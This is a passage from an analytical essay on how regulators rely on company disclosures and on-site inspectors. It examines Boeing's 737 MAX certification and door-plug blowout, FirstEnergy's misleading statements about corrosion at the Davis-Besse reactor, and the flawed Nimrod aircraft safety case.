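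Inexperience mattered more among the FAA staff who read Boeing's documents. The review found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office might have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. In February 2016, one of Boeing's representatives had noticed that some groups at the company described their testing plans in great detail while others gave none, and wrote that "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

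Much of the trouble came from scattered information. Separate groups at the FAA had each received part of it, but nobody had put the parts together. This can happen innocently, because engineers revising an old aircraft's paperwork naturally add a paragraph to one document and a line to another. But scattering information also makes it easier to avoid attention, and Boeing's 2013 decision shows that some of its staff wanted to avoid it.

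Boeing also withheld information outright. The MAX's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, so Boeing was required to deliver aircraft with a working alert. In 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, but kept delivering them without telling the FAA or the airlines. One of its authorised representatives also knew. In January 2021, in an agreement that deferred its prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

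The simulator result is different because Boeing had no legal duty to share it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called Boeing's silence inexcusable and said it was a strong reason to require disclosure.

### What Congress made companies disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Companies that want a type certificate for an airliner must now give the FAA safety-critical information about it, including:

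- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the pilots
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that breaks the rules unless software corrects it
- the safety assessments for these systems and failures.

Companies must also report later changes that would materially alter their disclosures, and the pilots' manuals must describe the automatic systems. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

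Nearly every item corresponds to something that went wrong with MCAS. Under this law, Boeing would have had to describe the 2016 redesign and very probably the simulator result. This would have given FAA specialists a better chance to question Boeing's four-second assumption, although the law could not have made Boeing reveal that the assumption was wrong, since Boeing believed it.

Congress also changed ODA so that the FAA must approve each person who will act for it, and neither the FAA nor the company may stop these people from talking to FAA staff. Congress evidently thought the loss of direct contact had mattered. But permission to talk does not by itself create the familiarity that lets an engineer mention a half-formed worry.

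The FAA still needs people who can use what companies disclose. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were struggling to balance certification with oversight. It made 14 recommendations, and its website lists two as open. One of these is to update the rule for changed aircraft, which had let Boeing and the FAA assess the MAX mainly by how it differed from the previous model.

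New tests can also fall short. While recertifying the MAX, the FAA finally tested the assumption that had failed, using a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing, the company with the most at stake, had inappropriately influenced this testing.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel the size of a door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing.

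The design was sound this time. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets. Boeing's procedures required them to record the opening, and the record would have prompted an inspection once the plug was closed. Investigators found no such record, and Boeing could not tell them who had done the work. The investigators learned about the bolts partly from a photograph that employees had exchanged while discussing the aircraft's interior. It showed the plug back in place with bolts missing.

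The gap in the paperwork had little to do with tacit knowledge, because anyone who had opened the door plug could have recorded it in a few minutes. Skill still played a part in the accident, since only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had opened a plug before, and that person was on holiday. The safety board mainly blamed Boeing for not giving workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow the procedure consistently. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

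An inspector who checked only the aircraft's file would have seen nothing wrong. Unrecorded work leaves the same file as no work at all.

### Returning authority to Boeing

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft, the aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Given those dates, the FAA itself would have issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft, and this independent sign-off at the end of the production line did not reveal the missing bolts.

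After the blowout, the FAA also capped production of the MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between. It returned full authority over certificates for both models to Boeing on 20 July 2026. As evidence, the FAA said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026).

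The agreement between Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors is better evidence than a well-kept file. Both groups were examining aircraft from the same factories, so if Boeing's staff had been much less strict, they should have reported fewer faults. But the groups could also agree because they missed the same things, since many parts are out of sight by the time an aircraft is finished. Boeing's staff also presumably knew that the FAA was watching their results. The FAA says its inspectors will keep monitoring the production lines and concentrate more on finding risks early in manufacturing. This makes sense after the door-plug accident, because a missing bolt is easiest to see before a panel covers it.

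The comparison covered only whether Boeing builds aircraft to the approved design. It provides no evidence of how well Boeing's representatives judge new designs, the part of certification that failed with the MAX.

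## The Davis-Besse reactor: documents, false statements and inspectors on site

Acid ate into the top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for at least four years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked on the site. Near the end of that time, the plant's operator gave the NRC false written answers about how well it had inspected the area. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, so it ought to notice more of what a company leaves out than the FAA, which depended on Boeing's documents partly because few of its staff saw Boeing's engineers at work.

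### What the NRC asked

A domed steel lid, called the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse. It is more than six inches (15 cm) thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it to hold the machinery for the control rods. The cooling water inside is at about 600°F (316°C) and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water that leaks out usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals, which do little harm. If the acid stays liquid, it can corrode the lid quickly, because only the inside is lined with stainless steel.

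In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which has reactors of a similar design, found cracks running around some of the nozzles. Earlier cracks had run lengthwise and worried the NRC less. A crack around a nozzle could let the pressure shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. The only outward signs at Oconee were small deposits of boric acid that looked like popcorn.

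That August the NRC sent the operators of such reactors a bulletin with questions. Operators of high-risk plants had 30 days to describe every inspection of the lid and nozzles in the past four years, including anything that had blocked the view. An operator that did not intend to inspect again by 31 December had to justify running the plant for longer. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report on the NRC's handling of the case, the operators of all but two of the high-risk reactors planned to inspect by that date. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling in spring 2002. Shutting down earlier would waste fuel, cost money and keep staff at work over Christmas.

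### What FirstEnergy answered

FirstEnergy's engineers could inspect the lid only when the reactor was shut down, roughly every two years. They pushed a camera on a pole through five-by-seven-inch openings into a space that narrowed to two inches at the top of the dome. An engineer had proposed cutting access doors, but the company put off the work for over a decade, mainly because of the cost.

The appeals court's opinion in United States v. Geisen, which the NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing, traces how the answers changed between drafts. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the 2000 inspection, first wrote that the small openings had limited the cleaning and that his team had inspected 95% of the nozzles. His colleague Prasoon Goyal doubted the figure because so much boric acid had covered the lid. Siemaszko changed the figure to a "majority" and later to 90%, which Goyal also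 questioned. FirstEnergy sent a letter on 4 September stating that the narrow space "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal thought the letter exaggerated how thorough the inspections had been, but he eventually signed the company's internal approval sheet.

The NRC was not satisfied. On 3 October David Geisen, an engineering manager, told NRC staff by telephone that FirstEnergy had inspected the whole lid. Two weeks later the company sent a table listing the condition of each nozzle at the last three inspections. An NRC inspector later reviewed the videos for the prosecution and counted the nozzles himself.

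| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said it had viewed (of 69) | Nozzles visible | Nozzles visible well enough for the bulletin's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 inspection mattered most because FirstEnergy based a calculation on it. If every nozzle had been sound in May 1996, no crack could be older than that. The company estimated that, in the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, so none would do so before late 2003. But if engineers had properly seen only 28 nozzles in 1996, the calculation gave no assurance about the other 41, any of which might already have been cracked.

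FirstEnergy also sent photographs that it called representative, but they left out the largest piles of boric acid. In November Geisen played parts of the inspection videos to NRC staff. Allen Hiser, who attended for the NRC, testified that Geisen skipped the worst parts of the 1996 tape and did not show the 2000 tape. He recalled Geisen saying, "if you think this tape is bad, the 2000 tape is even worse". Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape.

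### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

The NRC's staff had good reason to be suspicious without seeing the lid. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using, and they later decided it probably failed the fifth too. They drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, and it went to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November.

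A week later the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The NRC agreed after the company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed, and shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, found that it had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners unanimously rejected this finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had all agreed that running until February raised no significant safety concern. The cracks that engineers eventually found were of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame the staff for corrosion that nobody knew about.

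Meserve was right that the decision concerned cracks and that the staff had judged these well. But GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate, which included no uncertainty analysis. GAO thought the estimate was too low, yet even so it was above the level the NRC normally accepts. The NRC took a year to publish the staff's reasons, and Meserve conceded that the staff should have recorded them sooner.

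Any leak through the lid would have broken the plant's operating rules, but NRC officials believed that they needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground. They could not get that evidence without shutting the plant down to look. Their position resembles the demand that Thiokol's engineers prove that cold seals would fail. Meserve denied that the NRC required absolute proof, and pointed out that the draft order had a different legal basis, a lack of assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC could have ordered a shutdown on that basis, but it dropped the order before anyone had inspected the lid.

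### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002, and tests found cracks in five nozzles, three of them cracked right through. On 5 March workers were repairing one of these three, nozzle 3, when their cutting machine unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped over and was leaning on its neighbour, because much of the steel that should have held it was gone.

Workers washed the boric acid off the lid and found a cavity beside the nozzle. The inspection team that the NRC (2002) sent to the plant reported that the cavity was five to seven inches (13–18 cm) long and four to five inches (10–13 cm) wide. It went through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of the structural steel. Only the stainless steel lining, between 0.24 and 0.38 inches (6–10 mm) thick, still held back the pressurized water. The designers had added the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to withstand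 pressure. It had bulged by about an eighth of an inch (3 mm) and begun to crack.

If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the emergency systems would have had to keep the core from melting. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. FirstEnergy had wanted to run the reactor for another six weeks before shutting it down.

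### Penalties and prosecutions

In April 2005 FirstEnergy received a civil penalty of $5.45 million, then the largest in the American nuclear industry's history, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The following January it agreed to pay another $28 million so that prosecutors would defer criminal charges. The company also admitted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). More than $23 million of the $28 million was fines, and most of the rest paid for community projects.

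A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had compiled the answers. Geisen said he had not known the statements were false. In 2007 a jury convicted him on three of five counts, in what the trial judge called a close case, and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko, tried separately, was also convicted on three counts. Goyal, who had objected to the drafts and then signed the letter, accepted a deferred prosecution.

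Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, and FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity, far more than it paid in penalties. The company had a strong financial reason to look under the deposits years earlier, but it would have had to suspect a problem there to act on that reason.

### What a careful reader could have noticed

Even by its own figures, FirstEnergy saw less of the lid at each inspection. It claimed to have viewed 65 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, and said that boric acid had hidden some of the others. On 3 October it had claimed to have inspected everything, but by 17 October it said it had missed 24 nozzles at the latest inspection.

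One of FirstEnergy's technical arguments, about the four nozzles at the centre of the lid, was plainly weak. These included nozzle 3, where the cavity formed. The company wrote that it would not expect a crack in any of the four to leave deposits outside, because they fitted too tightly for water to escape. It calculated that each tube was at most 25 millionths of an inch wider than its hole. But the manufacturer had worked to tolerances more than ten times as large, so any of these nozzles could easily have had a gap around it. The NRC's inspection team called the company's conclusion unrealistic.

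A reader of the letters could therefore have worked out that the inspections were poor and getting worse, but would have had to watch the videos to learn that 45 should have been 23, or that only five nozzles had been clear enough to meet the bulletin's standard. Hiser saw the videos in full only in 2002, during the investigation, and found much more boric acid than FirstEnergy's account had led him to expect. If he remembered correctly, Geisen had told the NRC in November 2001 which tape to ask for.

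The plant was much more honest in its internal records than in its letters. In 1996 Goyal reported seeing only 50 to 60% of the lid. In the same report he warned that the remaining deposits made it hard to tell a cracked nozzle from a leak at the flanges, the bolted joints above the lid. In 2000 the logs described workers using crowbars on "solid rock hard deposits". The records also undermined the company's usual explanation that the acid had dripped from the flanges. Engineers had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, yet the deposits kept growing.

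Hardly any of this knowledge was tacit. Engineers had put the important facts on paper or on tape, and the company had sent the NRC a more reassuring version. A regulator could have discovered the difference by comparing the company's letters with those records, and the NRC's resident inspectors worked at the plant, where the records were kept.

### What the inspectors on site saw

The inspectors knew of several warning signs, including an increase in unexplained leakage of cooling water. Until mid-1998, this leakage was usually about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8, largely because of a relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the leakage remained between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, and searches for the source found nothing definite.

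Boric acid was also spreading through the containment building around the reactor. Workers had seldom needed to clean it off the air coolers, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they did so 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but by June 1999 workers were changing them every two days, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The filters had collected fine rust particles. NRC inspectors mentioned this in their reports, praised FirstEnergy's efforts to find the cause and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

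The clearest sign was rust-coloured boric acid running from the openings in the lid. A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 shutdown he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of it. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He said they would not have worried him, because he had not known what rust and boric acid together might mean. The other inspector thought he had probably read the report and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy later recorded that it had cleaned the lid before the restart.

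### Why nobody recognised the damage

Each sign had an ordinary explanation. The faulty valve accounted for much of the lost water, and the flanges at Davis-Besse had leaked for years. The losses were also within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so the inspectors had no rule to enforce. FirstEnergy later calculated that the crack beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

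The written knowledge that would have helped had not reached the people on site. FirstEnergy had written in its own procedure that corrosion would most likely show up as rust-stained boric acid. The NRC had warned the industry about boric acid for more than 20 years, but the regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the warnings. Resident inspectors said the NRC's technical reports were too long to keep up with.

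Specialists at headquarters might have recognised the signs, but they did not hear about them. GAO found that the residents had not fully communicated what they saw because they did not think it important. The inspector general put more of the blame higher up. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, says that a resident inspector did report the conditions to his manager in the regional office, but that the information did not reach other managers there. Notes from the NRC's own review, in *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (Starefos, 2002), are consistent with Bell's account. They record that staff up to branch chief knew about the repeated cleaning and had discussed it in morning meetings. But the branch chief whose staff oversaw the inspection of the lid said he had heard nothing about it. As with Boeing's MCAS software, different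 offices each had part of the information.

The NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer, so it did fewer inspections there and asked fewer questions while its regional staff dealt with plants in trouble. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year from June 1997 and again for about eight months before the 2000 inspection. Under a system introduced that spring, inspection reports no longer included anything the NRC considered minor, such as leaks within the limit.

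Some of the failure came from ignorance that better communication would not have fixed. NRC staff did not fully understand when leaking acid would stay wet enough to corrode steel, and they expected it to dry on a hot lid. A 1987 industry study had found that concentrated acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year, fast enough to go through the lid in about 20 months. French regulators took cracked nozzles more seriously. They made operators remove the insulation and test the nozzles at every refuelling, so they did not have to infer corrosion from rust in an air filter.

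The resident inspectors could not look at the lid while the reactor was running. Their best chance came during refuelling shutdowns, when hundreds of other jobs competed for their attention. Being on site gave them access to the photographs and the people who had taken them, but they still had to judge which of the plant's several thousand problem reports a year deserved a second look. They lacked the interactional expertise in corrosion to press FirstEnergy's engineers about the colour of a deposit.

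The Davis-Besse case shows that a regulator can have both documents and inspectors on site and still miss a hazard, if neither the people reading the documents nor the inspectors know what to look for. It does not prove that on-site inspectors are ineffective, because nobody counts the accidents they prevent by pointing out faults early.

### What resident inspectors do and how they qualify

The NRC tried out resident inspectors in 1974 and began the full programme in 1978. The programme now has about 150 inspectors. On a typical day, according to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, walk through parts of the plant and watch tests or repairs. They check whether the operator has fixed the problems it has recorded, and they ask workers whether they have any safety concerns. Sometimes they come at night or at weekends. They publish their assessments in quarterly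 reports, which the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says anyone can read.

Many inspectors have worked in the nuclear industry or served on the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships, while others come straight from university. They take courses at a training centre in Tennessee, visit plants and work alongside experienced inspectors. They must then satisfy a board of at least three people that they can apply what they have learned to situations they are likely to meet at a plant. This is a sensible way to test judgement that a written examination would miss, but it covers only the problems the examiners think to raise, and before 2002 they might well not have asked about rust in a filter.

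After Davis-Besse, an NRC task force recommended training staff to recognise signs of leaking coolant and to keep a questioning attitude. Recognising the signs is fairly easy to teach, and the NRC has added training on boric acid and cracking. A questioning attitude is harder to teach, because an inspector has to decide which of many plausible explanations to doubt. All inspectors now take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years.

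The NRC also limits how close inspectors get to the people they oversee. It lets them stay at one plant for no more than seven years, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with its staff, and discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. These rules reduce the danger of regulatory capture, but inspectors may hear less gossip, and when an inspector moves on, her years of knowledge about whose word to trust go with her.

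### How the NRC assesses safety culture

The inspectors at Davis-Besse had also missed a change in the company's safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it competes with other goals. After the cavity was found, the NRC concluded that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. The company had restarted the reactor with known leaks, and the restart schedule had limited how much boric acid workers could remove. One worker had to repair an air conditioner without a respirator, although he feared breathing in the residue.

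The NRC changed its oversight system in 2006. Until then, neither its inspections nor its performance indicators had measured safety culture directly. *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training text on the Reactor Oversight Process, describes how an inspector who finds a fault also identifies the habit that contributed most to it. For example, the inspector might decide that staff were unsure and should have stopped, but carried on. If the same habit lies behind several faults in one assessment period, the NRC treats it as a theme. A theme that appears in three consecutive assessments becomes a formal issue for the operator to address.

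When the NRC sees such a pattern, it concludes that a plant has a poor safety culture only after qualified staff have carried out a separate assessment. The operator often does this first, and the NRC reviews the result. At plants with the most serious problems, the NRC can also conduct its own assessment. Its assessors interview employees individually and in groups, watch meetings and work in progress, and compare what they hear with the plant's records. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. For instance, employees may tell an interviewer that they would always stop an unsafe job, but the records will show how often anyone has done so.

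This is an improvement on reading a company's statement of its values. But the process normally starts with faults that inspectors have already found and judged to be more than minor. Between 2000 and the discovery of the cavity, Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best available. Inspectors who had dismissed the leaks as minor would have had few faults to sort into themes. In 2004, GAO urged the NRC to look for early signs of decline in how a company approaches safety. The NRC objected that such involvement in a company's operations would amount to managing the plant.

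### INPO: candour in private

The industry has its own inspectors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each American plant about every two years. The team watches crews at work, interviews staff and grades the plant. Many of its members work at other plants. Because they have run reactors themselves, they can recognise bad habits that an outsider might miss, and the plant's engineers can talk to them as colleagues.

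INPO gives its report to the company and does not publish it. The argument for secrecy is that managers will speak more freely, and reviewers will criticise more bluntly, if their words cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The reports still put pressure on companies within the industry. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and every company has reason to press the weakest to improve, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

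Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has acted on a criticism, or whether reviewers go easy on people who may one day review them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

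NRC inspectors can read INPO's confidential plant reports on site. This gives the regulator a second opinion from people with more experience of running reactors, but the public must trust the NRC to respond to it. INPO's reviews did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse either, and the public cannot read the reports to find out whether INPO's teams had noticed anything wrong. Confidential reviews are probably useful for finding problems, but they cannot reassure people who already doubt both the industry and its regulator.

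### Pressure to inspect less

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on operators. The inspectors remained, and the NRC was still recruiting for the resident inspector programme that August.

Some inspections do waste time, and inspectors with fewer routine checks could follow up more of what puzzles them. But it is hard to know beforehand which checks are unnecessary. In 2000, acid was already eating into the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor when the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion. It did so because inspectors had been too busy with higher priorities to use the procedure much.

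## The Nimrod safety case: a complete file for an unsafe aircraft

At Davis-Besse, the evidence of damage lay in separate logs, videos and photographs, and nobody had put it together. British regulators in several industries try to prevent this by requiring a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In March 2005 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed one for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force's maritime patrol aircraft. Eighteen months later, a fire hazard listed in that safety case destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

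### Claim, argument and evidence

The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe for sea patrols, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. If a fuel pipe runs close to a hot duct, one smaller claim might be that a fire there is very unlikely. The writer could argue that a fire needs both leaking fuel and a surface hot enough to ignite it, and that the design prevents both. The evidence might include records of past leaks, tests of the pipe's couplings and an inspection of the duct's insulation. A reader who doubts the claim can then see which step to challenge.

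Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe this approach in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. The case should also cover what happens after approval. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* says a safety case typically has to show that the organisation has identified all the risks, controls them and keeps checking that the controls work.

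A safety case can still leave out a good deal. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* observes that in many safety cases context is "assumed knowledge" and assumptions are often implicit. For instance, an argument about leaks might depend on mechanics replacing a seal every year, though nobody has written this down.

### Why Britain adopted the method

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended requiring each operator to make its own case for safety.

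*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore rules as a British regulator, gives two reasons for moving from detailed regulations to safety cases. Technology was changing too fast for the regulations to keep up. Even platforms that look alike also differ in design and equipment, so one set of rules could not cover the dangers of all of them. Cullen kept some fixed requirements alongside the safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a wider European shift from compliance with set codes to arguments that developers and operators construct themselves.

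A safety case is therefore a demanding kind of disclosure, because a company has to explain why its tests are enough. While writing the explanation, it may discover that they are not. The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

### A hot duct in a fuel bay

The Nimrod was derived from the De Havilland Comet, an airliner whose early models had broken up in flight in 1954. XV230, the aircraft that exploded, was the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969. At about that time, its manufacturer fitted a duct to carry hot air between the engines. British Aerospace connected a further cooling system to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, fuel could reach pipes at about 400°C (750°F) in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage.

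On 2 September 2006 XV230 had just refuelled in the air when fire broke out in that part of the aircraft. The crew could not reach it, and the bay had no automatic fire-extinguishing system. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military Board of Inquiry, working from photographs and recovered recordings, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on the duct.

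The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he accepted the board's account of the fire. The report's summary, reposted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking coupling as the next most likely. Nobody can be sure which it was, but in either case a safety case should have dealt with the danger from the hot duct.

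### Four years of work

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft in service, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

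BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of them, it only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, which covered a fire started by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. The review found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised.

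The people who received the work could have found the gap by reading it. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

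Someone with no special knowledge of aircraft could have seen that many entries were unfinished. But because QinetiQ was involved and the project team had accepted the work, it looked as though both an independent party and the customer had checked it. Haddon-Cave later complained that audits of military safety cases generally covered the process and not the substance.

The project team then had to settle the open hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". It had a new reason for doubt, because a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. The forum post *Nimrod Information* reproduces what appear to be the inquiry's findings on that failure. They say that corrosion went unnoticed because the duct had no maintenance policy, and that the failure damaged the seals of fuel couplings, which leaked. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call".

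In October 2005 a defence newsletter reported that the safety case had won a bronze award in a BAE Systems innovation scheme, according to a copy that the forum user Tappers Dad (2007) posted online.

### "Safe anyway"

According to Haddon-Cave, the work was poor mainly because those involved already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

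Relying on a service record can be reasonable. Airliners have been about as safe as the FAA predicted largely because new models resemble old ones with long records. But the Nimrod's record was weaker evidence than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half of those 30 years, and the RAF began flying the fleet much harder in the late 1990s. The aircraft was also ageing, and delays to its replacement forced the RAF to keep it longer than planned. The record showed that the early Nimrod had usually been safe in the conditions of the time, but it showed much less about the safety of an old, modified Nimrod refuelling over Afghanistan.

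The aircraft's record also contained warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" to describe how people had come to accept the leaks. People trusted the record even though the MOD did not monitor trends in leaks and had not analysed the history of duct failures.

The review also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation. The part of the MOD that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on this period, reports that the project team's leader, George Baber, felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a tier of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber's team but did not excuse them. Army Technology reports that Baber told the inquest it was a "fundamental design flaw" to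 put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe, a layout anyone could have seen before the accident.

### What the crews and mechanics could have added

The Nimrods flew from RAF Kinloss in Scotland. Haddon-Cave said that nobody who flew or maintained them there had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

A forum contributor who signed as Ed, apparently a member of a Nimrod crew, wrote that the safety case ran to almost 2,000 pages and that engineers at BAE Systems and the project team had made many assumptions about how crews used the aircraft's systems and how it would behave if some of them failed. According to Ed, the engineers sometimes relied on warnings and fire suppressants that did not exist, and sometimes overlooked existing warnings and emergency drills. An anonymous post is weak evidence, and Ed claimed to have seen only a little of the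 document. But the official review also found that operators were too little involved, and Haddon-Cave said that the case had not dealt with the lack of fire suppression in the bay.

Mechanics knew from daily work where fuel leaked and how often, which a designer cannot learn from drawings, and they could have contributed this knowledge to the safety case. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe them as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration. The consultants who wrote such cases might never have visited the aircraft.

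The MOD had already dismissed a warning about conditions at Kinloss. In 1998 an airworthiness review reported declining experience, low staffing and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Notes from a meeting that September described the review as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". NASA's managers had objected to Boisjoly's worry about cold seals on similar grounds. When Haddon-Cave visited Kinloss ten years after the review, ordinary staff raised many of the same concerns.

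Little of this knowledge was tacit in the sense of being impossible to put into words. A mechanic could have counted leaks, and a crew member could have pointed out that the bay had no extinguisher. Nobody asked them, so what they took for granted stayed out of the file. By contrast, BAE Systems knew how much work was unfinished and withheld that information.

Consulting the mechanics might not have been enough either, because people who deal with leaking fuel every week can come to see it as normal. The mechanics could have reported how often fuel leaked, but it might have taken an outsider to find that alarming, or a designer to point out the hot duct nearby.

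### Shorter cases written by the people who run the system

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he did not want to abolish safety cases. He thought a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He was judging with hindsight, but his view is plausible because the Nimrod safety case had at least listed the hazard.

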